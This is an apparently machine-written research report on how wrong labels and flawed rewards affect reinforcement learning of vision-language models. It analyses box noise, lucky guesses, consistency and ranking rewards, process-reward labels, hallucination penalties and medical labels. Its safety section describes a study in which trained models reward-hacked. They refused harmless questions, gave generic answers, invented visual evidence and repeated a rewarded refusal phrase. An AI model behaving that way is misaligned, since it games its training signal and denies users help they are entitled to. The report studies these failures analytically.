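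Neuhaus and Hein's audit suggests that annotators' errors are not random, since the errors depended on the kind of object and models made some of the same mistakes.

Some experiments probably exaggerate the overlap between annotators' mistakes and the model's. Yang and colleagues took their active wrong labels from the model's latest answers because fixed wrong labels are not reliably active. Even if a model gave each of 400 fixed wrong labels as its answer half the time, the chance of all 400 appearing in groups of eight rollouts would be only 21%. The copied labels changed with the model's mistakes, whereas a stored label can become inactive when the model stops making that mistake. Real annotation errors therefore probably do more harm than random boxes and less than labels copied from the model's latest mistakes.

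### Slightly inaccurate boxes

In *Think, Look, and Revise*, Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) tested a subtler kind of error. Their system, ReVISE, trains a vision-language model to use tools such as an object detector, check the results and correct mistakes. Part of the GRPO reward depends on the IoU between the model's boxes and reference boxes drawn by Gemini-2.5-Pro. The researchers inspected 1,000 training examples and found noticeable location errors in about 2% of the boxes.

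They then shifted the coordinates of the reference boxes by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 5% or 10% of the box's width or height, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the altered data. The table gives accuracy on three tests of counting and spatial understanding.

| Reference boxes | CountBench | CVBench | BLINK-HARD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.92 | 83.83 | 63.89 | 74.21 |
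| Shifted by 5% | 74.30 | 83.08 | 63.37 | 73.58 |
| Shifted by 10% | 71.27 | 79.76 | 60.52 | 70.52 |
| No reward for boxes | 73.68 | 81.15 | 61.20 | 72.01 |

The 5% shift lowered scores by 0.63 points on average, and the 10% shift lowered them by 3.69. With the 10% shift, the model scored lower on every test than it did with no reward for boxes.

These boxes were not obviously bad. If the four edges moved independently, the boxes shifted by 10% had an average IoU of about 0.74 with the originals, and the misaligned area averaged about 31% of the original box (own calculation). The VenusBench-GD audit allowed roughly 40% misalignment, so most of these boxes would probably have passed. A box can therefore pass an audit and still be too inaccurate for a graded reward. This may be because small errors in the reference box determine which rollout gets the highest reward when all the rollouts give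 good boxes.

Cheng and colleagues give only one result for each setting, so part of the difference may be chance. Their experiment also changed only the reward for boxes and left the answer labels correct. The shifts had no consistent direction, unlike the errors of an annotator who always leaves a wide margin. A model trained on that annotator's boxes would learn to leave the same margin, which would be harmless for most clicks but could matter when two buttons are close together.

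### When a labelling habit becomes learnable

If annotators tend to answer "no" when they are unsure whether a partly hidden object is in a photograph, the model might learn to do the same instead of getting better at detecting such objects. Whether copying the annotators increases its reward depends on how well it can interpret the image and how consistently they answer this way.

Assume that the right answer to these unclear questions is "yes" half the time, and that the model reads the image correctly with probability $p$ in either case. Annotators wrongly record "no" for a share $h$ of the questions whose right answer is "yes", and label the rest correctly. If the image looks like a "yes" to the model, the stored label is "yes" with probability

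$$p(1-h)$$

Once this falls below one half, the model gets more reward by answering "no" even when it sees the object. This happens when $h$ is about 29% for a model that is right 70% of the time, and about 44% for one that is right 90% of the time. The correct answer is "no" for half of these questions, so only about 14% or 22% of the labels for unclear questions would be wrong, respectively (own arithmetic).

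These errors might barely change the average noise rate. If one question in ten is unclear, a 14% error rate on those questions adds only 1.4 percentage points to the dataset's noise rate. J for the dataset would be close to 1, even though the model would get more reward on the unclear questions by ignoring the visual input.

To learn the habit of answering "no" to unclear questions, the model must recognize them, perhaps from a blurred image or from the wording. It must also sometimes answer "no" to them already, because GRPO can only reinforce answers the model gives. The calculation shows which behavior earns more reward, but not how quickly the model will find it. A model that gets better at reading the images early in training might never adopt the habit, just as the models in the arithmetic experiment ignored "python" when it earned a reward only half the time.

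What the model learns from correctly labelled questions also matters. Yang and colleagues estimate the noise rate below which right answers keep gaining on wrong labels early in training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

$G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. The coupling $\gamma$ measures how much learning the right answer to a correctly labelled question also favors the right answer to a wrongly labelled one. If $G_c = G_n$, the limit is 50% when $\gamma = 1$ and 20% when $\gamma = 0.25$ (own arithmetic). The formula has no term for wrong labels that reinforce one another, as they would if they came from the same habit, so the limit for such errors may be lower.

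A test set labeled by the same annotators can hide their consistent errors. If they always count teddy bears as bears, a model that learns to do so will score higher on their test. This may just be a convention, which does no harm if users share it. But if the annotators answer "no" whenever an object is hard to see, the model will score well while learning to miss objects. Only a test with independently checked labels would reveal these misses.

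### The missing experiment

To test whether annotation errors in image datasets behave like random noise, researchers would need to train models on three versions of one multimodal dataset, with the same images and questions but different labels. They would exclude questions with no single right answer. The first version would keep the original labels, the second would use corrected labels, and the third would replace some of the corrected labels with random wrong ones to match the original's noise rate. If models trained on the original labels did no worse than those trained on the random errors, the annotators' errors would be behaving like random noise, at least for that dataset.

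The comparison would need repeated runs on several model families, since noise tolerance differs so much between them, and a large test set with checked labels. At an accuracy of about 80%, roughly 3,200 questions would give the difference between two independent scores a standard error of one percentage point (own arithmetic).

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For annotation errors, researchers would also measure how often the rollouts match the wrong labels. If that rate rose on new questions whose labels contain the same kind of error, the model would be learning the annotators' habit, not just memorising individual labels.

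None of the studies discussed so far makes this full comparison, although other studies may. *TimeLens* changed the questions along with the labels, Yuan and colleagues corrected only false negatives, and Zhu and Kang tested human errors only in database queries. Existing corrections to image datasets mostly cover validation and test sets, so researchers would probably have to correct a training set first.

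## Does a correct answer show that the model read the image correctly?

A model can misread an image and still be rewarded, even if every label in the dataset is correct. Most multimodal datasets store only the final answer, so the verifier has nothing to check the reasoning against. For example, if a model is asked to count the mugs in an image of three mugs and a sugar bowl, a rollout that mistakes the sugar bowl for a mug and overlooks one of the real mugs still answers three and earns the full reward.

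That reward is correct if only the answer matters. If the trainer also wants the model to read the image correctly and reason soundly, the reward is a false positive, and the trainer could not detect it from the labels in the dataset.

### Guessing on a four-option question

Suppose a model can't read the photograph and chooses among the four options at random. Each rollout has a 25% chance of earning the reward by answering A. A group of eight has two rewarded rollouts on average, and 90% of groups have at least one. If exactly two rollouts are rewarded, each gets an advantage of +1.73, so GRPO strongly reinforces whatever they made up about the mugs (own arithmetic).

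Suppose the model reads the image correctly in half of its rollouts and guesses in the rest. In a typical group of eight, the model reads the image and gives the correct answer, A, in four rollouts, and guesses A, B, C and D once each in the other four. Five answers are right, one of them by luck, and all five get the same advantage of +0.77.

If the goal is to reward reading the image correctly, the false-positive rate here is 25% and J is 0.75. A model that reads the image correctly always gets the reward, while one that guesses gets it a quarter of the time, so training should still favor reading, but more slowly. A shortcut that always works is more harmful. If a question's wording gives away the answer, a model that ignores the image gets as much reward as one that looks at it, and J for that question is zero.

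A model is less likely to guess the right answer to an open-ended question than to a multiple-choice one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, compared training on the two formats using geometry problems from Geometry3K. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points with multiple-choice questions and by 12.0 points with open-ended ones. They attribute the gap to lucky guesses, although removing the options also changes how hard the questions are.

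### How many right answers have faulty reasoning

Wang and colleagues also took 100 right answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B from each of six benchmarks and compared the reasoning with published solutions. On average, 25% of the right answers had faulty reasoning. The last column of the table gives the share of right answers that would be lucky guesses if every question had four options and every wrong answer came from a random guess. The model would then make, on average, one lucky guess for every three wrong answers, so if a share $p$ of all its answers is right, lucky guesses make up $(1-p)/(3p)$ of the right ones (own arithmetic).

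| Benchmark | Accuracy | Right answers with faulty reasoning | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 73.7% | 11% | 12% |
| M3CoT | 65.5% | 14% | 18% |
| WeMath | 62.5% | 15% | 20% |
| MathVerse | 57.7% | 16% | 24% |
| MMMU | 45.7% | 30% | 40% |
| MathVision | 24.1% | 64% | about 100% |

On every benchmark, the guessing model overestimates the share of right answers that have flawed reasoning, but it ranks the benchmarks correctly. A right answer is therefore weakest as evidence of sound reasoning when the question is hard, and trainers tend to select hard questions. The measured share includes mistakes in logic and calculation, so the share of right answers with a misread image is probably smaller.

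### Testing whether the answer is stable

Self-Consistency Sampling, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, tries to detect guesses by having the model finish the same reasoning several times. In most of their experiments, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete response, and the verifier checks the answer as usual.
2. The method keeps the first 80% of the response and discards the rest.
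3. It adds a random amount of visual noise to the image and has the model complete the response. It does this several times, with new noise each time.
4. It counts the different answers among the completions and adds a consistency reward, which is higher when there are fewer of them.

With $N$ options and $|\mathcal{A}|$ different answers, the consistency reward is

$$r_{\text{con}} = c\,\frac{N - |\mathcal{A}|}{N}$$

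where $c$ sets its weight. If four completions all choose A, the reward is $0.75c$. If they choose A, A, B and C, it is $0.25c$. Four random guesses among four options produce 2.7 different answers on average, for a reward of about $0.32c$ (own arithmetic).

The method assumes that sound reasoning always leads to the same answer and that faulty reasoning leads to several. Wang and colleagues tested the first assumption on 100 responses with sound reasoning per benchmark, and the completions almost always agreed. But this was an easy test, because they removed only the final answer, after the reasoning had probably reached its conclusion.

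Like majority voting, the second assumption fails when the model consistently misreads the image. If the first 80% of a response states that there are four mugs, every completion will probably choose B, and the response will then earn the full $0.75c$ even though B is wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 16,000 multiple-choice questions using GRPO and three related algorithms that calculate the advantage differently. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks, which was 54.9 before this training.

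| Algorithm | Answer reward only | With consistency reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 64.5 | 0.9 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3 | 63.0 | 1.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9 | 62.9 | 2.0 |
| RLOO | 57.8 | 65.5 | 7.7 |

About a third of the 7.7-point average gain comes from ScienceQA (own arithmetic), where plain RLOO lowered the score from 73.7 to 53.9 and the consistency reward brought it back to only 68.8. The other gains over plain RLOO were 10.3 points on MathVerse, 8.1 on M3CoT, 7.6 on MMMU, 3.6 on MathVision and 1.7 on WeMath. With two other models, the average gains over plain RLOO were 3.2 and 1.6 points. The extra computation lengthened training from 12.5 to 17.2 hours, though Wang and colleagues call it negligible.

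The share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 25.0% in the untrained model to 21.2% in the trained one, a drop of 3.8 points with a standard error of about 2.2 (own arithmetic). The consistency reward may not have caused the drop, because any training that raises accuracy should reduce the share of lucky guesses. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the answer reward alone, which would help separate the two effects.

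### Ranking the answers that pass

A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which matches the label. Their method keeps the verifier and also compares the rollouts that pass it. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads these rollouts together and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. Each rollout scores one point for every passing rollout ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The method divides this score by the number of comparisons, subtracts the group's average and adds the result to the ordinary reward.

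In the group with four sound readings, one lucky guess and three wrong answers, suppose the judge ties the four readings and ranks the guess last. Each reading scores $(1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625$ and the guess scores 0. The five scores average 0.5, so the final rewards are 1.125 for each reading, 0.5 for the guess and 0 for each wrong answer. After group normalization, each sound reading's advantage rises from +0.77 to +0.96, and the lucky guess's advantage falls from +0.77 to −0.24 (own arithmetic).

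Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A judge model checked whether the reasoning in each response supported its answer. The last column counts only correct answers that passed this check.

| Training | Right answers | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Answer reward only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| With a separate score for each rollout | 53.8% | 52.3% |
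| With ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points but barely changed the share of answers that were both right and consistent. That share rose to about 51.2% after 20 to 30 training steps and then fell back, so stopping early might have preserved some of the benefit without a judge.

Ranking improved both measures, but neither shows whether the model read the image correctly. The judge used in training receives only text. It can penalise a rollout that counts four mugs and then answers three, but it would probably approve one that confidently describes three mugs in the wrong places.

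### Rewarding the reading separately

To check whether the model read the image correctly, a trainer needs labels for what is in the image. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) uses such labels to train one part of the model. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a projector converts these for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. GRPO normally uses the same advantage to update all three. If the encoder captures a diagram correctly but the language model makes an arithmetic mistake, training penalises both.

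Their method, module-specific policy optimization, adds a checklist of short questions about each diagram, such as what length is marked on side AB. The model answers the whole checklist 12 times, and each attempt earns a positive reward if more than 70% of its answers are right and a negative one otherwise. The size of the reward depends on how strongly the answers suggest that the model's true accuracy, $\phi$, is above or below 70%:

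$$|S| = |2\Pr(\phi > 0.7) - 1|$$

The calculation treats every accuracy as equally likely before the model answers. With four questions, four right answers score +0.66, three score +0.06 and two score −0.67 (my calculation). The method compares each attempt with the other 11 and gives more weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. The resulting advantage updates only the encoder, while the projector and language model still learn from the final answer.

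Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,101 geometry problems and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. The untrained model scored 33.61.

| Signal used to train the encoder | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers (plain GRPO) | 35.20 |
| None (encoder frozen) | 35.87 |
| Final answers and checklists | 36.13 |
| Checklists only | 37.21 |

Freezing the encoder worked slightly better than training it on final answers, which suggests that the answer reward did little to improve it. But the 0.67-point difference is only about one standard error, while the full method's 2.01-point lead over plain GRPO is about three (own arithmetic). These standard errors leave out variation between training runs. Applying both signals to all three parts lowered the score to 34.00, so the benefit depended on keeping the two signals separate.

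The direct evidence that the model reads images better is more modest. On checklists for new problems, it answered 7,084 of 11,316 items correctly, or 62.6%, compared with 61.1% for PAPO, a competing method (own arithmetic).

Checklists also need labels, and Cho and colleagues had the model GPT-5.6 Luna write all 6,628 questions and answers. If one of four stored answers is wrong, an attempt that reads the diagram perfectly earns +0.06 instead of +0.66. As with wrong final answers, comparing attempts cancels this loss if they all read the diagram correctly, but not if some match the wrong stored answer. The choice of questions also matters, and average accuracy was 36.04 with an earlier checklist prompt that allowed questions the problem text already answered.

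### Reading a fact and using it

A model can read a fact in an image correctly and then ignore it. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) addresses both how the model reads the image and whether it uses what it reads. The first stage trains the model to attend to the relevant parts of the image, which Gemini-3-Flash has marked with boxes. The second stage hides those parts and finds the words in the response whose predicted probabilities change most. A correct answer earns an extra reward if the model attends to the image at least about twice as much when producing those words as it does elsewhere in the response.

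To measure how well a model reads an image separately from how well it uses what it read, the researchers used Gemini-3-Flash to list the visual facts needed for 788 geometry and mathematics questions, then to check whether each response stated those facts correctly and used them in its reasoning. The last column multiplies the two shares to give the proportion of all needed facts that a response both stated correctly and used (our calculation).

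| Model | Facts stated | Stated facts used | Accuracy | Facts stated and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 65.2% | 63.3% | 26.5% | 41% |
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 41.8% | 37% |
| VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 41.9% | 41% |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 45.1% | 41% |

Vision-SR1, whose training rewards visual descriptions, stated the most facts but used only half of them. The researchers conclude that accuracy depends more on using facts than on stating them. But VPPO, which gives more weight to words that depend on the image, raised accuracy by 15 points over the untrained model with almost no change in either measure. Faithful-MR1 did not use a larger share of the needed facts than the untrained model did. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something these measures don't capture, such as better calculation or better reading of the image that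 the model did not put into words.

### Errors in step-by-step labels

Another way to look beyond the final answer is to score each step of the reasoning with a process reward model. Jia and colleagues tried one that took the image as input, but accuracy reached only 49.1%, almost the same as before training. They suggest that the trained model's responses drifted from those the process reward model had learned to judge.

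The labels used to train process reward models can also be wrong. Labelling every step by hand is expensive, so developers often use Monte Carlo estimates. They have a model continue from each step many times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. *VisualPRM400K-v1.1*, a dataset with 3.17 million labelled steps, uses 16 continuations per step and counts a step as correct if even one reaches the right answer.

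This rule accepts many bad steps. If each continuation from a faulty step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of 16 will succeed 56% of the time. If each continuation guesses at random among four options, the figure is 99% (own arithmetic). The labels used for step-level rewards can therefore mark lucky guesses as correct, although these rewards are meant to catch them.

A stricter rule rejects some correct steps, because a correct step in a hard problem may also succeed only once. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that requiring at least three successes lowered the F1 score of a process reward model based on InternVL2.5-8B from 65.1 to 63.0 on steps that people had labelled. F1 balances missed errors against false alarms.

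They kept the original rule and chose which responses to train on. Their score for a response is

$$\text{BIS} = \bigl(p(1-p) + 0.05\bigr)\,R$$

where $p$ is the share of steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. The first factor favors a mixture of correct and incorrect steps, and the second favors reliable labels. A response with 60% of its steps labelled correct scores 0.23 if $R$ is 0.8 but only 0.03 if $R$ is 0.1. A response with no errors scores at most 0.05 (own arithmetic).

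| Training data | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 565,000 responses | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Random 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Selected 10% | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Selected 25% | 65.5 | 65.5 |

For InternVL, training on the selected 10% matched training on the full dataset, while Qwen needed about 25%. This saves training time but not labelling, because the selection uses the Monte Carlo estimates for every response. Li and colleagues also showed that the selected data helped a process reward model choose the best of 16 answers, but they did not use that model to provide rewards in reinforcement learning.

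### The case for rewarding only the answer

Rewarding only the answer takes fewer resources and still improves performance. The table compares four experiments that trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, each using different benchmarks. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much of the full method's gain came from the answer reward alone.

| Experiment | Untrained | Answer reward only | Full method | Share of gain from answer reward |
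|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54.9 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 91% |
| Jia and colleagues | 49.0 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 67% |
| *Faithful-MR1* | 45.5 | 47.9 | 51.3 | 41% |
| Cho and colleagues | 40.9 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 34% |

All four teams were promoting an addition to the answer reward, so they had little reason to exaggerate what the answer reward could do alone. The answer reward also carries some information about whether the model read the image correctly. Cho and colleagues had another model judge whether each response reflected a correct reading of the diagram. The share of responses that did had a correlation of 0.43 with the share that GRPO gave a positive advantage. The correlation was 0.72 with their checklist rewards.

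Written reasoning has another weakness as evidence, because it may not show how the model reached its answer. A model might count the mugs correctly and then describe them badly. Changing the image tests the model's reading more directly. DynaMath, one of the benchmarks in *Faithful-MR1*, presents ten visual variants of each problem and gives credit only if the model solves all ten. With the answer reward alone, the seven-billion-parameter model's DynaMath score rose from 20.4% to 22.2%. The three-billion-parameter model's score fell from 13.6% to 11.6%, even though its average over all seven benchmarks rose from 38.8 to 39.6. The full Faithful-MR1 method raised the DynaMath scores to 26.8% for the larger model and 18.6% for the smaller one. These results are better evidence for rewarding visual reading than the paper's counts of stated facts are.

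## Do unreliable rewards cause safety-relevant errors?

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but some do much more harm than others. Errors in the reward could lead a vision-language model to refuse harmless requests, answer dangerous ones, describe things that are not in the image, or make mistakes in medical tasks or when operating a computer. Most of the evidence concerns badly designed rewards and faulty verifiers, not wrong labels. None of the experiments discussed here adds a known share of wrong labels to multimodal training and then measures these kinds of harm, although other studies may have done so.

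### Answering or refusing

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. The team trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse. Only four of the nine public safety benchmarks they started with had enough suitable questions for the final dataset.

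Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, rated the risk of each question. Yao and colleagues called questions with no risk benign, those with low or medium risk ambiguous, and those with high risk risky. Qwen3.5-397B also wrote the reference responses. It answered benign questions normally, answered ambiguous ones with a brief safety note, and refused risky ones.

After fine-tuning on such responses, each model went through GRPO training with one of three rewards. The outcome-only reward depends mainly on the risk label and whether the response contains a refusal phrase. The answer-aware reward also gives up to three points for using words from the reference response. The evidence-aware reward adds points for naming things that Qwen3.5-397B had identified in the image, and deducts points for words found in neither Qwen's list nor the reference. All three deduct 0.01 points per word. The table gives the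 weighted points for refusing or answering under the first two rewards.

| Question | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

Qwen3-VL-235B then judged whether each response was reward hacking, based on unnecessary refusals, stock phrases and generic answers that didn't address the question. These are the hacking rates on 320 clearly benign or risky questions.

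| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but size did not solve the problem. The judge also scored each model's responses from 0 to 10 before and after reinforcement learning. With the outcome-only reward, the 32B model got worse on 54.9% of questions, and its average score fell by 0.64 points. With the answer-aware reward, it got worse on 26.4%, and its average rose by 0.22. The answer-aware reward raised the average at every size, even though 26% to 42% of responses got worse.

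To find out whether reinforcement learning was encouraging the failures, Yao and colleagues calculated a newly rewarded failure rate:

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\bigl[\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\bigr]$$

Here $y_{\text{RL}}$ is the trained model's response, $y_{\text{SFT}}$ is the response of the fine-tuned model it started from, and $r$ is the training reward. Suppose the trained model hacks on 40 of 100 questions. It earns more reward than the starting model on 60 of the 100, and hacks on 30 of those 60. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 50%, above the overall rate of 40%. Yao and colleagues found that the newly rewarded failure rate was also higher than the overall rate in both the 2B and 32B models, with the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards.

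The result links higher reward with hacking, but the starting model may have already failed on the same questions. A more direct measure would count failures only on questions the starting model handled well. The 54.9% figure is better evidence that training made the model worse, although it includes even slight drops in score.

### Why the outcome-only reward failed

Yao and colleagues blame the reward's asymmetry. Refusing a risky question earns six points more than answering it, while answering a benign question earns only three points more than refusing it. But GRPO divides the mean-centered rewards by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of this difference. If half of a group refuses, the advantages are about +1 and −1 for both kinds of question.

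The length penalty may have mattered more. Fine-tuning used mostly benign questions, so the model probably answered many of these in all eight rollouts. Every rollout then earns the same 1.5 points for answering, so its advantage depends largely on its length. If four answers have 100 words and four have 20, their rewards differ by 0.8 points, but GRPO scales this to advantages of −1 for the long answers and +1 for the short ones, the same as if four answers had been wrong and four right (own arithmetic). This would favor short, generic answers, which the judge counts as hacking. The answer-aware reward partly offsets this, because a longer answer can use more words from the reference.

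The judge's scores may also overstate the benefit of the answer-aware reward. Qwen models wrote the references, answered the questions and judged the answers, and the judge had access to both the risk label and the reference. This favors a reward that gives points for the reference's words. It also favors the starting model, which had learned to imitate responses from the model that wrote the references. The drop from 42.6% to 25.5% is too large to dismiss, but a sample of human judgements would help show how much the answers improved. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased.

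The hacking rate also doesn't measure whether training made the models more willing to answer risky questions, because the judge's definition of hacking covers unnecessary refusals but not dangerous answers. Dangerous answers do lower the 0-to-10 scores, but the averages combine their effect with that of every other kind of failure.

### Labels near a safety boundary

The rewards in this experiment were badly designed, but Yao and colleagues did not add wrong labels. The closest thing to a labelling error is that the outcome-only reward gives more points for refusing ambiguous questions, although the reference response answers them. This works like a wrong label on every ambiguous question, and because the error is systematic, the model can learn to refuse when in doubt. With ambiguous questions in the training set, refusing earned more than answering on 505 of 906 questions, compared with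 234 of 649 without them (own arithmetic).

When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions, the 2B model's hacking rate under this reward rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. In this second setting, 182 of the 512 test questions were ambiguous. If the rate on clear questions stayed at 42.6%, the model hacked on about 58% of the ambiguous ones (own arithmetic).

Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward's design rather than question difficulty. But the answer-aware reward favors answering ambiguous questions, and the 2B model's hacking rate still rose from 25.5% to 30.6% with it, almost as much as with the outcome-only reward. The points for refusing therefore explain little of the rise in this model. They may have contributed more in the 4B model, where the rate rose by 6.1 percentage points with the outcome-only reward and 3.3 with the answer-aware reward. Training a model only on clear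 questions and testing it on the ambiguous ones would help separate the effects of reward design and question difficulty.

Labels still matter a lot for the ambiguous questions near a safety boundary, because answering or refusing is a yes/no choice that leaves little tolerance for wrong labels. A model that is unsure will often do both across its rollouts, so an annotator who marks every borderline question as risky would teach it to refuse harmless requests, and one who marks them all as benign would teach it to answer some dangerous ones. This is an inference from how GRPO works, since Yao and colleagues did not vary the risk labels.

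### Checking the evidence

With the evidence-aware reward, a response can earn reward by naming a knife, a table and a window without using any of them to answer the question. Reward hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than with the answer-aware reward. Each difference is only about one standard error (own arithmetic), but hacking was higher at all four model sizes.

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues used a different check, in which Qwen3-VL-235B judged whether the image supported the response's claims. Adding this check to the answer-aware reward lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but they tested the two checks on different tasks, and the model that gave the rewards for charts also served as the judge. A fairer test would use both checks on the same questions, with a judge from another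 model family.

The paper also reports a chart experiment that rewarded only the format of the response. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. The paper gives an example of a model that answers a chart question correctly but invents the visual evidence for its answer.

### One phrase that always earns a reward

To compare training algorithms, Yao and colleagues deliberately made the reward much worse. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned five points, whatever the question. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned one point, and everything else lost one. Long responses lost more points.

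GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53% across the 2B, 4B and 8B models. RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others, had rates of 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate was 67.2% in the 2B model, 48.5% in the 4B model and 45.5% in the 8B model. RLOO also worsened responses to harmless questions the most. After RLOO training, the 8B model gave worse responses to 86.1% of these questions than it had before. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a trainer is unsure of the reward.

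That recommendation may be based on slow learning rather than resistance to the faulty reward. The best strategy under this reward is to refuse everything, so an algorithm that learns faster does more damage in a fixed number of steps. GRPO also gained reward the most slowly in the 2B model. If one rollout in eight gives the exact phrase and the other seven contain no refusal, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, while RLOO gives it +6 because it does not divide by the standard deviation (own arithmetic, ignoring length). Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO protects the model.

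### Punishing true descriptions

Missing labels can discourage a model from describing what it sees. Suppose the kitchen counter also has a kettle on it, but the annotators listed only the mugs. If a description earns a reward of 1 when it names only listed objects and 0 otherwise, mentioning the kettle counts as a hallucination. If three of eight rollouts mention it, each gets an advantage of −1.29, while the other five get +0.77. The model learns to leave out the kettle even though it was there.

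A reward based on object annotations can wrongly penalize a model for mentioning an object that is in the image but not in the annotations. Annotators may have missed the object, as Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE, or nobody may have asked them to look for it. A trainer can avoid the false penalty by ignoring unlisted objects when computing the reward, but then the model earns nothing for describing them correctly.

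Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, built a dataset called DOPA that records whether each of 160 kinds of object is present in each of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. They did it in four steps:

1. They collected the objects that the model named in its own descriptions of the photographs. GPT-5.5 grouped the names, and the researchers edited the result into 160 labels with 894 alternative names.
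2. Qwen3.6-27B checked every label against every photograph, which makes 800,000 decisions (own arithmetic).
3. The researchers wrote stricter instructions for unclear objects. They had the model judge easily confused pairs, such as chairs and benches, together.
4. They checked 30 random photographs for each label by hand. If they found an error, they revised the instructions, repeated the annotation and drew another 30, until a sample had no errors.

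These labels are exhaustive within the list but not necessarily correct. A label that is wrong in 5% of photographs has a 21% chance of passing a single check of 30 photographs. Rare objects are a bigger problem. Nearly half of the labels apply to fewer than 100 photographs, so if the researchers sampled evenly, a check of one of these labels would include fewer than one photograph containing the object on average (own arithmetic). Such a check would provide little evidence that the "present" labels are right.

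Long and colleagues used the labels with a training method that rewards each short part of a description separately. A part gains one point if it correctly names a new object, loses one if it names an absent object, and loses 0.1 if it names nothing on the list. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way with either MSCOCO's original labels or DOPA. The table gives the share of named objects that were absent (false) and the share of present objects that the model named (covered). AMBER is a separate benchmark with its own annotations.

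| Training labels | False, DOPA labels | Covered, DOPA labels | False, AMBER | Covered, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 11.8% | 50.5% | 4.9% | 64.0% |
| MSCOCO | 11.6% | 52.0% | 4.6% | 66.1% |
| DOPA | 9.4% | 69.6% | 4.8% | 73.2% |

AMBER is the better test, because the DOPA columns favor a model trained on the same list. On AMBER, the new labels helped the model name more of the objects present, with little change in false objects. But DOPA both adds kinds of objects and fills in missing labels, so the comparison does not isolate the harm from wrongly treating objects as absent. Even with DOPA, a true statement that names only unlisted objects loses 0.1 points.

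Even with better labels, when Long and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO and DAPO, the model made fewer false claims but also said less. In detailed descriptions, the average number of separate facts fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and to 24.3 with DAPO. These algorithms assign one advantage to the whole description, so a single false object can lower the probability of every true statement around it. Rewarding each part separately kept the number of facts close to its original level. The tendency to say less therefore comes partly from the reward's design, not just from missing labels.

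### Medical images

Two literature searches found no experiment that adds known wrong labels to reinforcement learning for medical vision-language models. *Staged Voxel-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) deals with noisy annotations, but its model outlines structures in scans and does not use language. *MedFact-R1* (2025) does use unchecked labels in medical training, rewarding a model for matching pseudo-labels. Errors in medical labels may not be random. According to *Rep-GLS* (2025), differences between labels often reflect radiologists' uncertainty about a diagnosis.

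A low noise rate can hide a serious problem if the errors are concentrated in a rare disease. Suppose a disease appears in 5% of X-rays and the labels miss half of those cases. Only 2.5% of all labels are wrong, but on the X-rays that show the disease, "yes" and "no" earn a reward equally often. J is therefore zero on the images from which the model should learn to detect the disease (own arithmetic).

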